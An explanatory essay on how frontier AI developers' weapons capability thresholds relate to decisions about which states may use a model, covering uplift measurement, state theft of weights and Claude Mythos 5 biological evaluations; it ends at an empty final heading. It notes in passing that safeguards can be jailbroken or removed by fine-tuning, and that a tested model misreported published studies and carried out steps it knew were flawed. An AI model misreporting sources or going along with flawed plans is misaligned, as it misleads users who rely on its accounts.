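# Capability thresholds and decisions about which states may use an AI model

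## What are the two decisions, and why keep them apart?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The companies that build these models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, test them for a few abilities that could contribute to very large harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening questions and answers with separate AI models called classifiers, monitoring, and protecting the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them.

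Some thresholds concern states, such as CBRN-4 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which covered models that would substantially help the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons programs of moderately resourced states. But states, and the people and firms inside them, are also customers. A developer therefore has to judge both what a state's weapons program could do with a model and whether the state's government or residents should have the model at all. Choosing who gets the model, and in which version, is an access decision. Developers and governments make access decisions through country lists, customer vetting, contracts and export law.

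Most weapons thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools it had before. Measuring uplift requires specifying both the baseline tools and who is doing the task. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "counterfactual assistance" and takes the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For its threshold on help to non-experts, Anthropic's 2025 policy compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. It assumed attackers had funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise. A threshold's reference actor is the user it assumes, described by skill and resources.

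### From the test to the access decision

Developers usually begin by testing the model with its safeguards off. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The reason, as Anthropic explained in 2025, is that testers should assume attackers may find jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) or steal the weights. The tests therefore estimate what a determined adversary could get from the model, which may be far more than an ordinary customer would see.

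The developer then compares the model with the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, reviews a Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a crossing, but the group also considers how sound the tests were and can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless staff could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

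That rule mattered because the evidence is often unclear. In a post explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported had ambiguous results. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

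Once a model has crossed a threshold, or looks likely to, the developer chooses safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could occur in the proposed deployment, matches safeguards to each, and measures how well they work. The resulting Safeguards Report includes an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards and access limits. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The process can start before a model reaches a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and adding security controls.

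The last step is to decide who may use the model. It may go to the general public, or only to vetted users in a trusted-access program, who get a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot have. The companies' threshold tables do not list eligible countries. The rules on country eligibility are in terms of sale and in law.

Both policies have been changing. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still maps thresholds to protections, but it relies less on fixed safety levels and more on written arguments about risk, which the company publishes every three to six months. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,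 2026).

### The division, and three meanings of "actor-neutral"

The order above suggests an actor-neutral capability threshold, meaning one that assesses what the model could do for any state that obtained it, regardless of which state that is. The access rules would then settle which states get the model, and would openly discriminate between them. A finding that a model could substantially help a state program would hold for an ally as much as for an adversary, so the developer could sell to the ally and refuse the adversary without changing the finding.

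The case for this division is reconstructed from what Anthropic and OpenAI do and from the reasons they give for particular steps. Neither company defends the division as a doctrine under this name.

"Actor-neutral" could also mean at least three different things. A threshold is neutral in wording if its text mentions no particular state. It is neutral about the user if the measurement assumes no particular level of skill or resources, and neutral about harm if it involves no judgement about whose gain would be harmful.

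OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the 2025 framework, has only one of these properties. A model reaches it by giving meaningful help to "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known threats. The threshold is neutral in wording, since it names no country and a tester anywhere could apply it. It is not neutral about the user, because a result for novices is little evidence of how much the model would help a national laboratory that already employs experts. It is also not neutral about harm, because the risk OpenAI attaches to it is terrorism by non-state actors, which does not cover a government using the same help to build up its own arsenal.

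A threshold can easily be worded neutrally, since a drafter only has to leave out the names of countries. Complete neutrality about the user is probably too much to ask, because uplift has to be measured for some particular user. A defender of the division could instead pick one reference actor, say a team of a given size and training, and use it whichever state is under discussion. Neutrality about harm seems closest to the point of the proposal, but it is also the hardest to check from outside, since drafters may make judgements about harm when they choose which scenarios to test and never state them in the published text.

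### Why keep them apart

One reason to keep the decisions apart is that foreign policy changes faster than a model's capabilities. A government can lose its standing as a partner within days without any change to the model's weights. An order like the American one of June 2026, which decided access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by nationality, changes who may use the models but not what the models can do. If the capability finding depended on a state's standing, the developer would have to revise a technical result whenever an alliance shifted. It would also have a motive to find less danger when a large government contract was at stake. When the decisions are separate, a developer that supplies a government despite a worrying finding has to defend that as a choice about access.

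Keeping the two decisions apart also makes findings easier to compare across countries. Two countries with different enemies will not agree on who should have a model, but they might agree on what the model enables a given team of biologists to do. Anthropic recommends that countries which regulate AI harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. The company had earlier hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. A finding framed around one country's adversaries would be poorly suited to persuading them.

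So far, though, companies have mostly not achieved comparability. Anthropic concedes that its thresholds mostly failed to create the consensus it wanted, because they were far more ambiguous than it had expected and its own uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders. The baselines also differ. Both companies have had an almost identically worded threshold for help to people with basic technical training, but one measured that help against the tools of 2021 and the other against the online resources of 2023. Neutrality between states doesn't fix these problems, though it avoids adding another source of disagreement.

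The strongest reason to keep the two decisions apart is probably theft. Access rules bind customers, who agree to terms of use, but not a state that steals the model's weights. Such a state can also remove the model's refusals. Anthropic noted in 2025 that safeguards are likely to be easy to bypass or strip out through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. So the developer needs to know what a state could do with the model, even a state it would never sell to.

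Anthropic's security planning shows this dependence. Anthropic did not intend the ASL-3 security standard, which it applied from May 2025, to stop state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company. Its stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. That argument works only if somebody has measured how much the model would help a state that has no permission to use it.

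The more dangerous a model is, the harder it is to keep it from excluded states. Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4, on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The next level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, and RAND's report, as Anthropic quotes it, calls that level "currently not possible". So refusing to sell a model to the most capable states does not guarantee that they won't get it. A developer that had measured the danger only for its approved customers would not have measured it for the governments most likely to take the model by force or stealth.

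### The main doubt

A capability threshold matters because crossing it calls for safeguards. Some of those safeguards involve choosing who may use the model, so the threshold and access decisions partly overlap.

OpenAI's framework allows three kinds of claim to show that a deployment is protected against malicious users: that the model is robust, so users cannot extract the dangerous ability; that monitoring will catch them in time; or that the people with access will not misuse it. OpenAI calls the last of these "Trust-based Access". Measures that could support it include identity checks, usage policies written for particular actors, and conditions that vary by actor, such as rate limits, permission to fine-tune, or possession of the weights. On this approach, who gets the model is part of the evidence that the safeguards suffice, so the access decision cannot wait until the safeguards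 are settled.

Anthropic's arrangements have the same feature. Its safeguard plans of October 2024 begin with access controls that fit the safeguards to the expected users (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic vets partners who need an adjustment for their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of what they want to do. The 2025 policy let the company give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. A government can be a user of this kind, and some contracts already change the use rules for government customers.

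Suppose a model has crossed a threshold for help to state programs. One government uses the model through a monitored service with every refusal in place, while another runs a less restricted version on its own servers. The capability finding is the same for both, but the residual risk differs, and the threshold no longer requires a single set of safeguards. If the developer accepts the second arrangement because it trusts that government, its safety case now includes a judgement about that state.

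The developer tested the model with its protections off before choosing any customer, so the judgement enters late and the test result stands. But the tests are not wholly independent of access. OpenAI tailors them to the level of access it expects to give, and would fine-tune the model during testing if it planned to release the weights. It also treats new fine-tuning access, or a release of weights, as a change that can make an earlier Capabilities Report inapplicable, so an access decision can send the developer back to the first step.

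Whether a model needs to be tested again depends on the kind of access a customer gets, not on the customer's nationality. A test that includes fine-tuning should give the same result whichever government will do the fine-tuning, as long as the testers assume the same skill and resources. A developer could always test for the broadest access that any customer will get, but this would put more models over the threshold, including many that most people will only ever use through a filtered chat window.

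## Which actors do written thresholds describe?

CBRN-4, Anthropic's threshold for help to state weapons programs, was in force from 31 March 2025 to 24 February 2026. Anthropic replaced it with a threshold that it has since rewritten once. The newer wording describes a well-funded team that uses a model in place of a rare specialist, and it doesn't mention states.

### From state programs to well-resourced teams

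Anthropic's existing CBRN-3 threshold covered help to people with basic technical training. The worry was that many more people would become able to do this kind of damage. CBRN-4 concerned actors that already had experts. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crossed this threshold if it could "substantially uplift" weapons development in "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or removing technical barriers.

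In an appendix, Anthropic turned the headline threshold into something closer to a test. The model would have to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists roughly up to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This doesn't fit the headline very well, because the headline covers four kinds of weapon and a program with relevant experts, while the appendix covers only biology and starts from junior scientists. The appendix mentions a state only to describe the level the team has to reach, so the comparison would be the same if the biologists worked for a company or a sect.

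Anthropic hadn't settled what crossing CBRN-4 would require. It expected to need the ASL-4 standards, one level above ASL-3, and planned to describe them later. The same policy described ASL-4 security as protection against state-level adversaries stealing the weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, instead has a row for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help "threat actors" make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's example of a threat actor is a "moderately resourced" team with expert support. The row no longer mentions nuclear or radiological weapons, and it no longer uses the word "state".

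The new damage condition especially affects state programs. A model met CBRN-4 if it made a program substantially better at developing weapons. Under version 3.0, the model's help must lead to a usable weapon with effects worse than a pandemic's. This excludes a government that uses a model to modernise an ordinary chemical arsenal.

Anthropic revised the row again in version 3.3, in May 2026, and left it unchanged in July in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. The model must enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job, from designing the agent through testing and formulating it to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed.

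Anthropic explains these terms in four footnotes:

- The weapons must have the potential to cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.
- A well-resourced team is, for example, a program with millions of dollars and the support of people who recently finished PhDs at leading international programs.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.
- The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.

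This baseline is probably a little more demanding than the 2025 policy's, since the comparison team now explicitly has AI models to work with.

Anthropic revised the threshold in May to match more closely the threat it was worried about, according to its changelog. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' published terms, reports that Anthropic calls the revision a clarification and not a change of substance. That is hard to accept in full. The revision made the threshold easier to cross in one respect, because damage on the scale of COVID-19 now suffices where it previously had to be far greater. It also made the threshold harder to cross in another, because significant help now counts only if the model can replace the specialist from start to finish. Anthropic may have had the same scenario in mind throughout, but a tester could reach different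 verdicts from the same results under the February and May texts.

The people in the scenario hardly changed, though. In 2025 they were biologists with the skills of a new PhD, and in 2026 they are recent PhDs from good programs. The budget, "millions of dollars", is small for a government, and some private groups could afford it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had that much money and members with graduate training in science. When Anthropic dropped the word "state", it seems to have matched the headline to the team its appendix already described.

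Anthropic's current shorthand for this threshold is CB-2. The third-party summary *CB Threat Models* explains that CB-1 refers to the row for known weapons, which descends from CBRN-3. That row still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It also no longer gives a baseline. In 2025, Anthropic kept the comparison with 2023 to fix what the threshold meant, though it conceded that the comparison was hard to make in practice. It also kept a confidential list of specific weapons capabilities that would call for stronger protections. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body, so outsiders could not check whether it favoured any state.

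The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send governments recommendations for detecting and responding to them. It recommends considerably stronger protections for the whole industry, but doesn't commit to adopting them on its own. ASL-3 security was never meant to stop a state that specifically targets the company, so Anthropic now promises less protection against state theft than it expected to need for CBRN-4.

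### Where states and nuclear weapons went

Anthropic's policy does still mention states. Another of its thresholds covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as weapons development. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends protections that hold even against users backed by "top-tier states".

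This threshold comes closer than CB-2 to the worry that a government could use AI to gain a decisive military advantage. It applies to allied governments too, since an ally's sudden gain would also upset the balance of power. But for now Anthropic tests only AI research under this threshold, because that field suits current models and is easier to assess. A model that could speed up a nuclear weapons program but had no comparable skill in chemistry, biology or AI research would therefore not cross any weapons threshold that Anthropic currently measures. It would have counted under the headline wording of CBRN-4, although the appendix had a working definition only for biology.

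OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) made a similar change earlier, moving nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories, which have thresholds, to the research categories, which don't. OpenAI argues that basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. Builders also need fissile material and specialised equipment. A company therefore can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The same reasoning may well apply to Anthropic, although its changelog gives no reason for dropping these weapons.

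The classification of nuclear information gives the US government a part in the judgement. If a model could make a nuclear threat much easier to develop, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". The United States has a nuclear arsenal and an interest in which other countries get one. OpenAI also describes the nuclear danger as help that a weapons developer could use "while remaining undetected". This description fits a country secretly building its first bomb much better than it fits the United States or China, because the recognised nuclear powers don't hide that they have weapons programs.

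### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one, High, covers help to novices. A model reaches the higher one, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the most serious class of biological agents on a list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved.

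The second route is arguably the most neutral threshold compared here, because it assumes no user. The result depends on what the model and the equipment can do together. Somebody still has to own the laboratory, and which agents are "regulated" depends on whose regulations apply, but these compromise neutrality much less than choosing a reference actor does.

A developer can learn little about large state programs from either threshold, apparently because of OpenAI's general method. OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the outcome could not have been brought about at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with tools like those available in 2021. If a state could already make a particular weapon in 2021, help in making it adds little that is net new, except perhaps a lower cost. The rule leads OpenAI to focus on novices and novel weapons without favouring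 any country by name. However, OpenAI draws on feedback from the US government and its partners, among others, when it decides which capabilities to track. Anthropic had a comparable link under its 2025 policy, in which it promised to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed more than the company's basic protections.

These thresholds date from April 2025. OpenAI expected then to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it appears not to have done so. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. When a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, came out at the same level in late October, Help Net Security was still using the April 2025 definitions. The rewrite that Constantin reported in August may change the biological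 wording too.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, sets "critical capability levels". The weapons wording the company adopted in September 2025 concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources and doesn't specify whether they belong to a state. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its definitions that month to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels in some fields, which, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, start a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation before a model reaches the critical level. The company also raised its security standard for protecting model weights against misuse risks, to deal with insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. The weapons wording could therefore cover a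 poor state's program, even though the security standard is aimed at private attackers.

At least twelve developers have published policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The table lists the thresholds discussed above.

| Threshold | Actor described | Baseline | Country named | What crossing triggers |
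|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (2025) | Moderately resourced state programs; in the appendix, a team at the level of new PhD biologists | The world of 2023 | None | Probably ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had yet to describe |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | None given | None | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses |
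| Anthropic, CB-2, versions 3.3 and 3.4 (2026) | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | None | As in version 3.0 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | None given | None | ASL-3 protections or better |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical (2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | None | High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
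| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical (2025) | An expert, or no user at all | None given for this level | None, but it cites a US list of agents | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, nuclear and radiological (2025; research category) | Any actor, with "undetected" as a condition | None given | United States, as a body to consult | Stronger safeguards, and possibly further action |
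| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift (2025 wording) | Actors with low to medium resources | No date given | None | Stronger mitigations and security |

No company names a country as a user whose gain in capability would be dangerous. The only country mentioned is the United States, which OpenAI would consult about the danger.

### One government's position inside a definition

Legislators have been more explicit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes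 some risks, including those from lawful activity of the federal government.

Under the act, the danger from a foreign government using a model for weapons work can count as a catastrophic risk. The danger from the US federal government using the same model for the same work can't count if the government is acting lawfully, however many people might die. A developer following the statute would therefore find less catastrophic risk if the work moved from a foreign ministry to a federal laboratory. The clause determines which dangers count before anyone measures them, but it doesn't determine who may have the model.

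Because the exception applies only to what is "lawful", it offers little protection to a federal biological or chemical weapons program. American law forbids the development of biological weapons, and the United States has joined the treaties that ban both kinds. But the United States lawfully maintains and modernises a nuclear arsenal, so in practice the exception matters most for nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's own thresholds now hardly cover.

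California's drafters may have written the clause simply to stay out of federal business, since a state legislature has very limited power over the federal government. They need not have thought that federal weapons work is harmless. But they could have stayed out of federal business by limiting the act's duties. They put the exception in the definition instead, so it applies wherever the act uses the term, including in the safety frameworks that large developers have to publish.

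New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a different term, "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The harm could result from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, among other causes, and the definition made no exception for the federal government. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's, and the definition now appears to exempt lawful federal activity too.

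The European Union instead dealt with military use by limiting the scope of its AI Act. The act doesn't apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. This exclusion is broad because it treats all governments alike, so a purely military system falls outside the act whether French or foreign forces use it. But the act's definition of "systemic risk", its term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, has no exception for governments. A developer that sells such a model to ordinary European customers would presumably still have to consider what a weapons program could do with it, even if defence ministries were also customers.

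Companies can keep the statutory definitions out of their own thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Californian act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer could therefore report under its own policy that a model would substantially help any nuclear program, while leaving American use out of its risk assessment for California.

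### Is "moderately resourced" neutral?

Anthropic used the phrase "moderately resourced" in both CBRN-4 and version 3.0. The phrase names no state, but it excludes countries with few experts and little money, as well as the richest military powers. A developer that measured only how much a model helps the states in between would miss any gain by the American weapons program, however large.

Drafters have a reasonable technical basis for choosing the middle band, because uplift is probably greatest there. A top program already employs people who know what the model could teach it, and a very poor one can't make use of good advice. But a small improvement in a major power's weapons could put more people at risk than a large improvement in a program that has never produced a working weapon. A drafter who chooses the middle band has in effect decided to worry more about new capabilities than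 about the growth of existing ones. Many people would agree with that choice, but a finding about model capability can't establish that it is right.

The phrase applies equally to all states within the band. A mid-sized democracy and a sanctioned dictatorship with similar budgets and laboratories would get the same result. But CBRN-4 concerned state programs, and most countries have renounced biological weapons. In recent reports on arms-control compliance, the US State Department has named North Korea and Russia as having offensive biological weapons programs. So a rule that covers every state's program equally may describe only a few real ones, nearly all in countries that the United States regards as adversaries. The rule is still neutral in the sense that matters for the division between capability and access, because it would also cover an ally that started such a program. The drafters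 may nonetheless have had particular countries in mind.

Another problem with "moderately" was that Anthropic never attached a figure to it. The 2026 footnotes are better on this point because anyone can check whether a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, whichever government pays them. Testers also have less discretion to decide how rich a hostile country is. Some discretion remains because Anthropic adds that it is focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors", and someone has to judge who those actors are.

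The new wording also fits some states better than others, because a model that can replace the few hundred leading specialists offers the most to a government that employs none of them. CB-2 is therefore mainly informative about countries that lack top experts, and the United States is presumably not one of them. To describe the strongest programs, a developer would need a second reference actor that already has the specialists. Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses such an actor, described as large, top-tier teams, but the company hasn't begun testing that threshold for weapons development.

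## Can a capability be measured without choosing whose program it helps?

Uplift is the difference between two probabilities. For an actor *a*:

uplift(*a*) = P(*a* succeeds with the model) − P(*a* succeeds with the baseline tools)

Success needs a definite meaning, such as producing a working weapon within three years. Without a deadline, a program that would eventually have succeeded anyway shows no gain, even if the model saves it years of work. An actor's staff, equipment and money affect both its chance of succeeding without the model and how much of the model's advice it can use, so the same model gives different amounts of uplift to different actors.

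Suppose, with invented numbers, that three weapons programs get the same model:

| Program | Chance with baseline tools | Chance with the model | Gain | Ratio | Share of failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weak) | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 2.4 | 7% |
| B (middling) | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 1.8 | 36% |
| C (strong) | 90% | 92% | 2 points | 1.02 | 20% |

Program B gains the most in percentage points, which the formula measures, but Program A gains the most as a ratio because its chance of success more than doubles. If the tester instead measures the share of failures the model prevents, B again ranks first, but C moves ahead of A. The choice of measure therefore determines which program looks most worrying, even when no country has been named.

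The formula also caps Program C's gain at ten points however good the model is, so C could never reach a 15-point threshold. Yet if C's weapon would kill 15 times as many people as B's, C's two-point gain would add more expected deaths than B's 25-point gain. A developer that cares about expected deaths has to weight uplift by damage, and it can't get those weights from testing the model.

The calculation needs a starting point, but it doesn't need the name of a state. For example, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited for threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons.

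Some of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with different safeguards, score the model without assuming who is using it. In one, the model gets measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others, and designs new sequences that should score higher. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, grades the answers against those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. But Anthropic calls the result an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient", since sequence design is only one of many skills that a weapons program needs. A tester still has to assume who is using the model and what else they have before estimating from the score how likely somebody is to build a weapon.

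### Keeping access out of the result

Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to keep a capability finding independent of access rules. Most of the tests of Mythos 5 that involved people used an earlier, "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference. In September, Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 had worse scientific judgement than the finished model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the results.

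A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August shows why it is useful to test models with their safeguards off. For eleven months, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on some traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company then revised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It had no reason to revise its view of what the models could do, because it had measured that without those safeguards.

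Testers also have to get as much out of the model as a determined user would. This is called elicitation, and it takes good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic paired biologists with people who specialise in using language models, and gave them web search and research tools. In the chemistry tests, users with more expertise got more capability out of the model. Weak elicitation therefore probably understates the danger most for strong programs, which have the experts to draw out more of the model's capability.

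The LessWrong post *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that Anthropic may have fallen short here. In the RNA task, the model had a budget of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes), worth about $50 at the public price. The human participants had two to three hours, and the review puts their wage at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, but says this is hard to establish without more information. If the review is right, a wealthy program could get better results than Anthropic reported just by spending more.

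Anthropic also treats the difficulty of elicitation as a reason to doubt that Mythos 5 is over the threshold. In its experience, the model's scientific performance drops quickly when users steer it badly. That is a good reason to expect ordinary users to achieve less with it, but the argument is weaker for CB-2, whose reference actor has millions of dollars and could hire skilled users.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. If a developer compared its model with its competitors' current models, uplift would shrink as those models improved, and a very dangerous model could show none. Anthropic's policy avoids this by comparing CB-2 with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Its tests follow the policy loosely, using a baseline with no AI. The control group in the chemistry trial had the internet but no model, and in another exercise the graders estimated how long the work would have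 taken without AI tools. The two baselines may differ little for novel weapons, since the models of 2023 were much weaker, but nobody has measured the difference.

Anthropic again uses a moving baseline when it turns from capability to risk. It thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. But it does not consider the risk of such access higher than for other models on the market. That comparison may be relevant to whether Anthropic should release the model, but it doesn't make the model less useful to a state that steals it.

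### How Mythos 5 could help a team and still fall short

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

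These statements are compatible because CB-2 now tests whether the model can replace a scarce specialist throughout the whole job, rather than uplift as the formula defines it. In another invented example, a team has a 10% chance of success alone, 25% with the model and 60% with a world-leading specialist. The uplift is 15 points, and the model more than doubles the team's chances. But the team would still do far better with the specialist, so the model hasn't replaced one. A model can therefore help a lot and still fall below a threshold of this kind.

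There was considerable evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Expert red-teamers, who try to get harmful help out of a model, described it as the strongest they had evaluated. They included an outside panel run by the consultancy Deloitte. Several said the model did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. In the chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists who used the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. On a virology test with images, developed by the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, the model scored 0.56, against an expert average of 0.22.

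Anthropic got its strongest sign of CB-2 capability from a harmless problem. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease, and the biologists in the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

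Anthropic concludes that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise can't quite show that, because no team worked without the model. There were also only six teams, so even if generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The result is consistent with the gap having closed or only narrowed.

In a separate trial, however, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Across the tests, the model mostly recombined published ideas and rarely offered new ones. It also tended not to challenge the user's plan, and sometimes carried out steps in which it had already identified a flaw. Anthropic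 considered these weaknesses disqualifying for CB-2, since world-leading specialists are valuable largely for their ideas and judgement.

That is a reasonable reading of the current threshold, but the result depends heavily on the wording, which Anthropic had introduced only two weeks before the release. The February version required significant help, not a substitute for a specialist, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 comes very close to describing such help. The model might still have stayed below the February threshold because of its stricter condition on damage, and there is no evidence that Anthropic changed the text to suit this model. Still, a reader who knew only that Mythos 5 "does not cross CB-2" would badly underestimate what the company thinks it can do.

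Anthropic also didn't base its safeguards on the verdict alone. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted users access to those abilities in Mythos 5. It judged Claude Opus 5, released in July, to be CB-1 but not CB-2, like the Mythos models, but gave it a narrower set of safeguards. So Anthropic was acting on how close each model seemed to be to the threshold, as well as which side it fell on.

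In September, Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2. Experts scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights like those a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, meaning it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The chemists' average score was 2, but it would have been 3 without the third chemist.

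Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with five teams, and this time the specialists scored slightly higher. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, the firm that ran the exercise, think generalists now largely overcome the gap in expertise, with specialists keeping a modest edge because they notice technical details. The model also sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and it drew up plans that ignored practical limits such as a small staff.

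The LessWrong review agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2 but objects that the verdict depends on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. The chemistry scores support this objection.

### A randomised trial, but with novices

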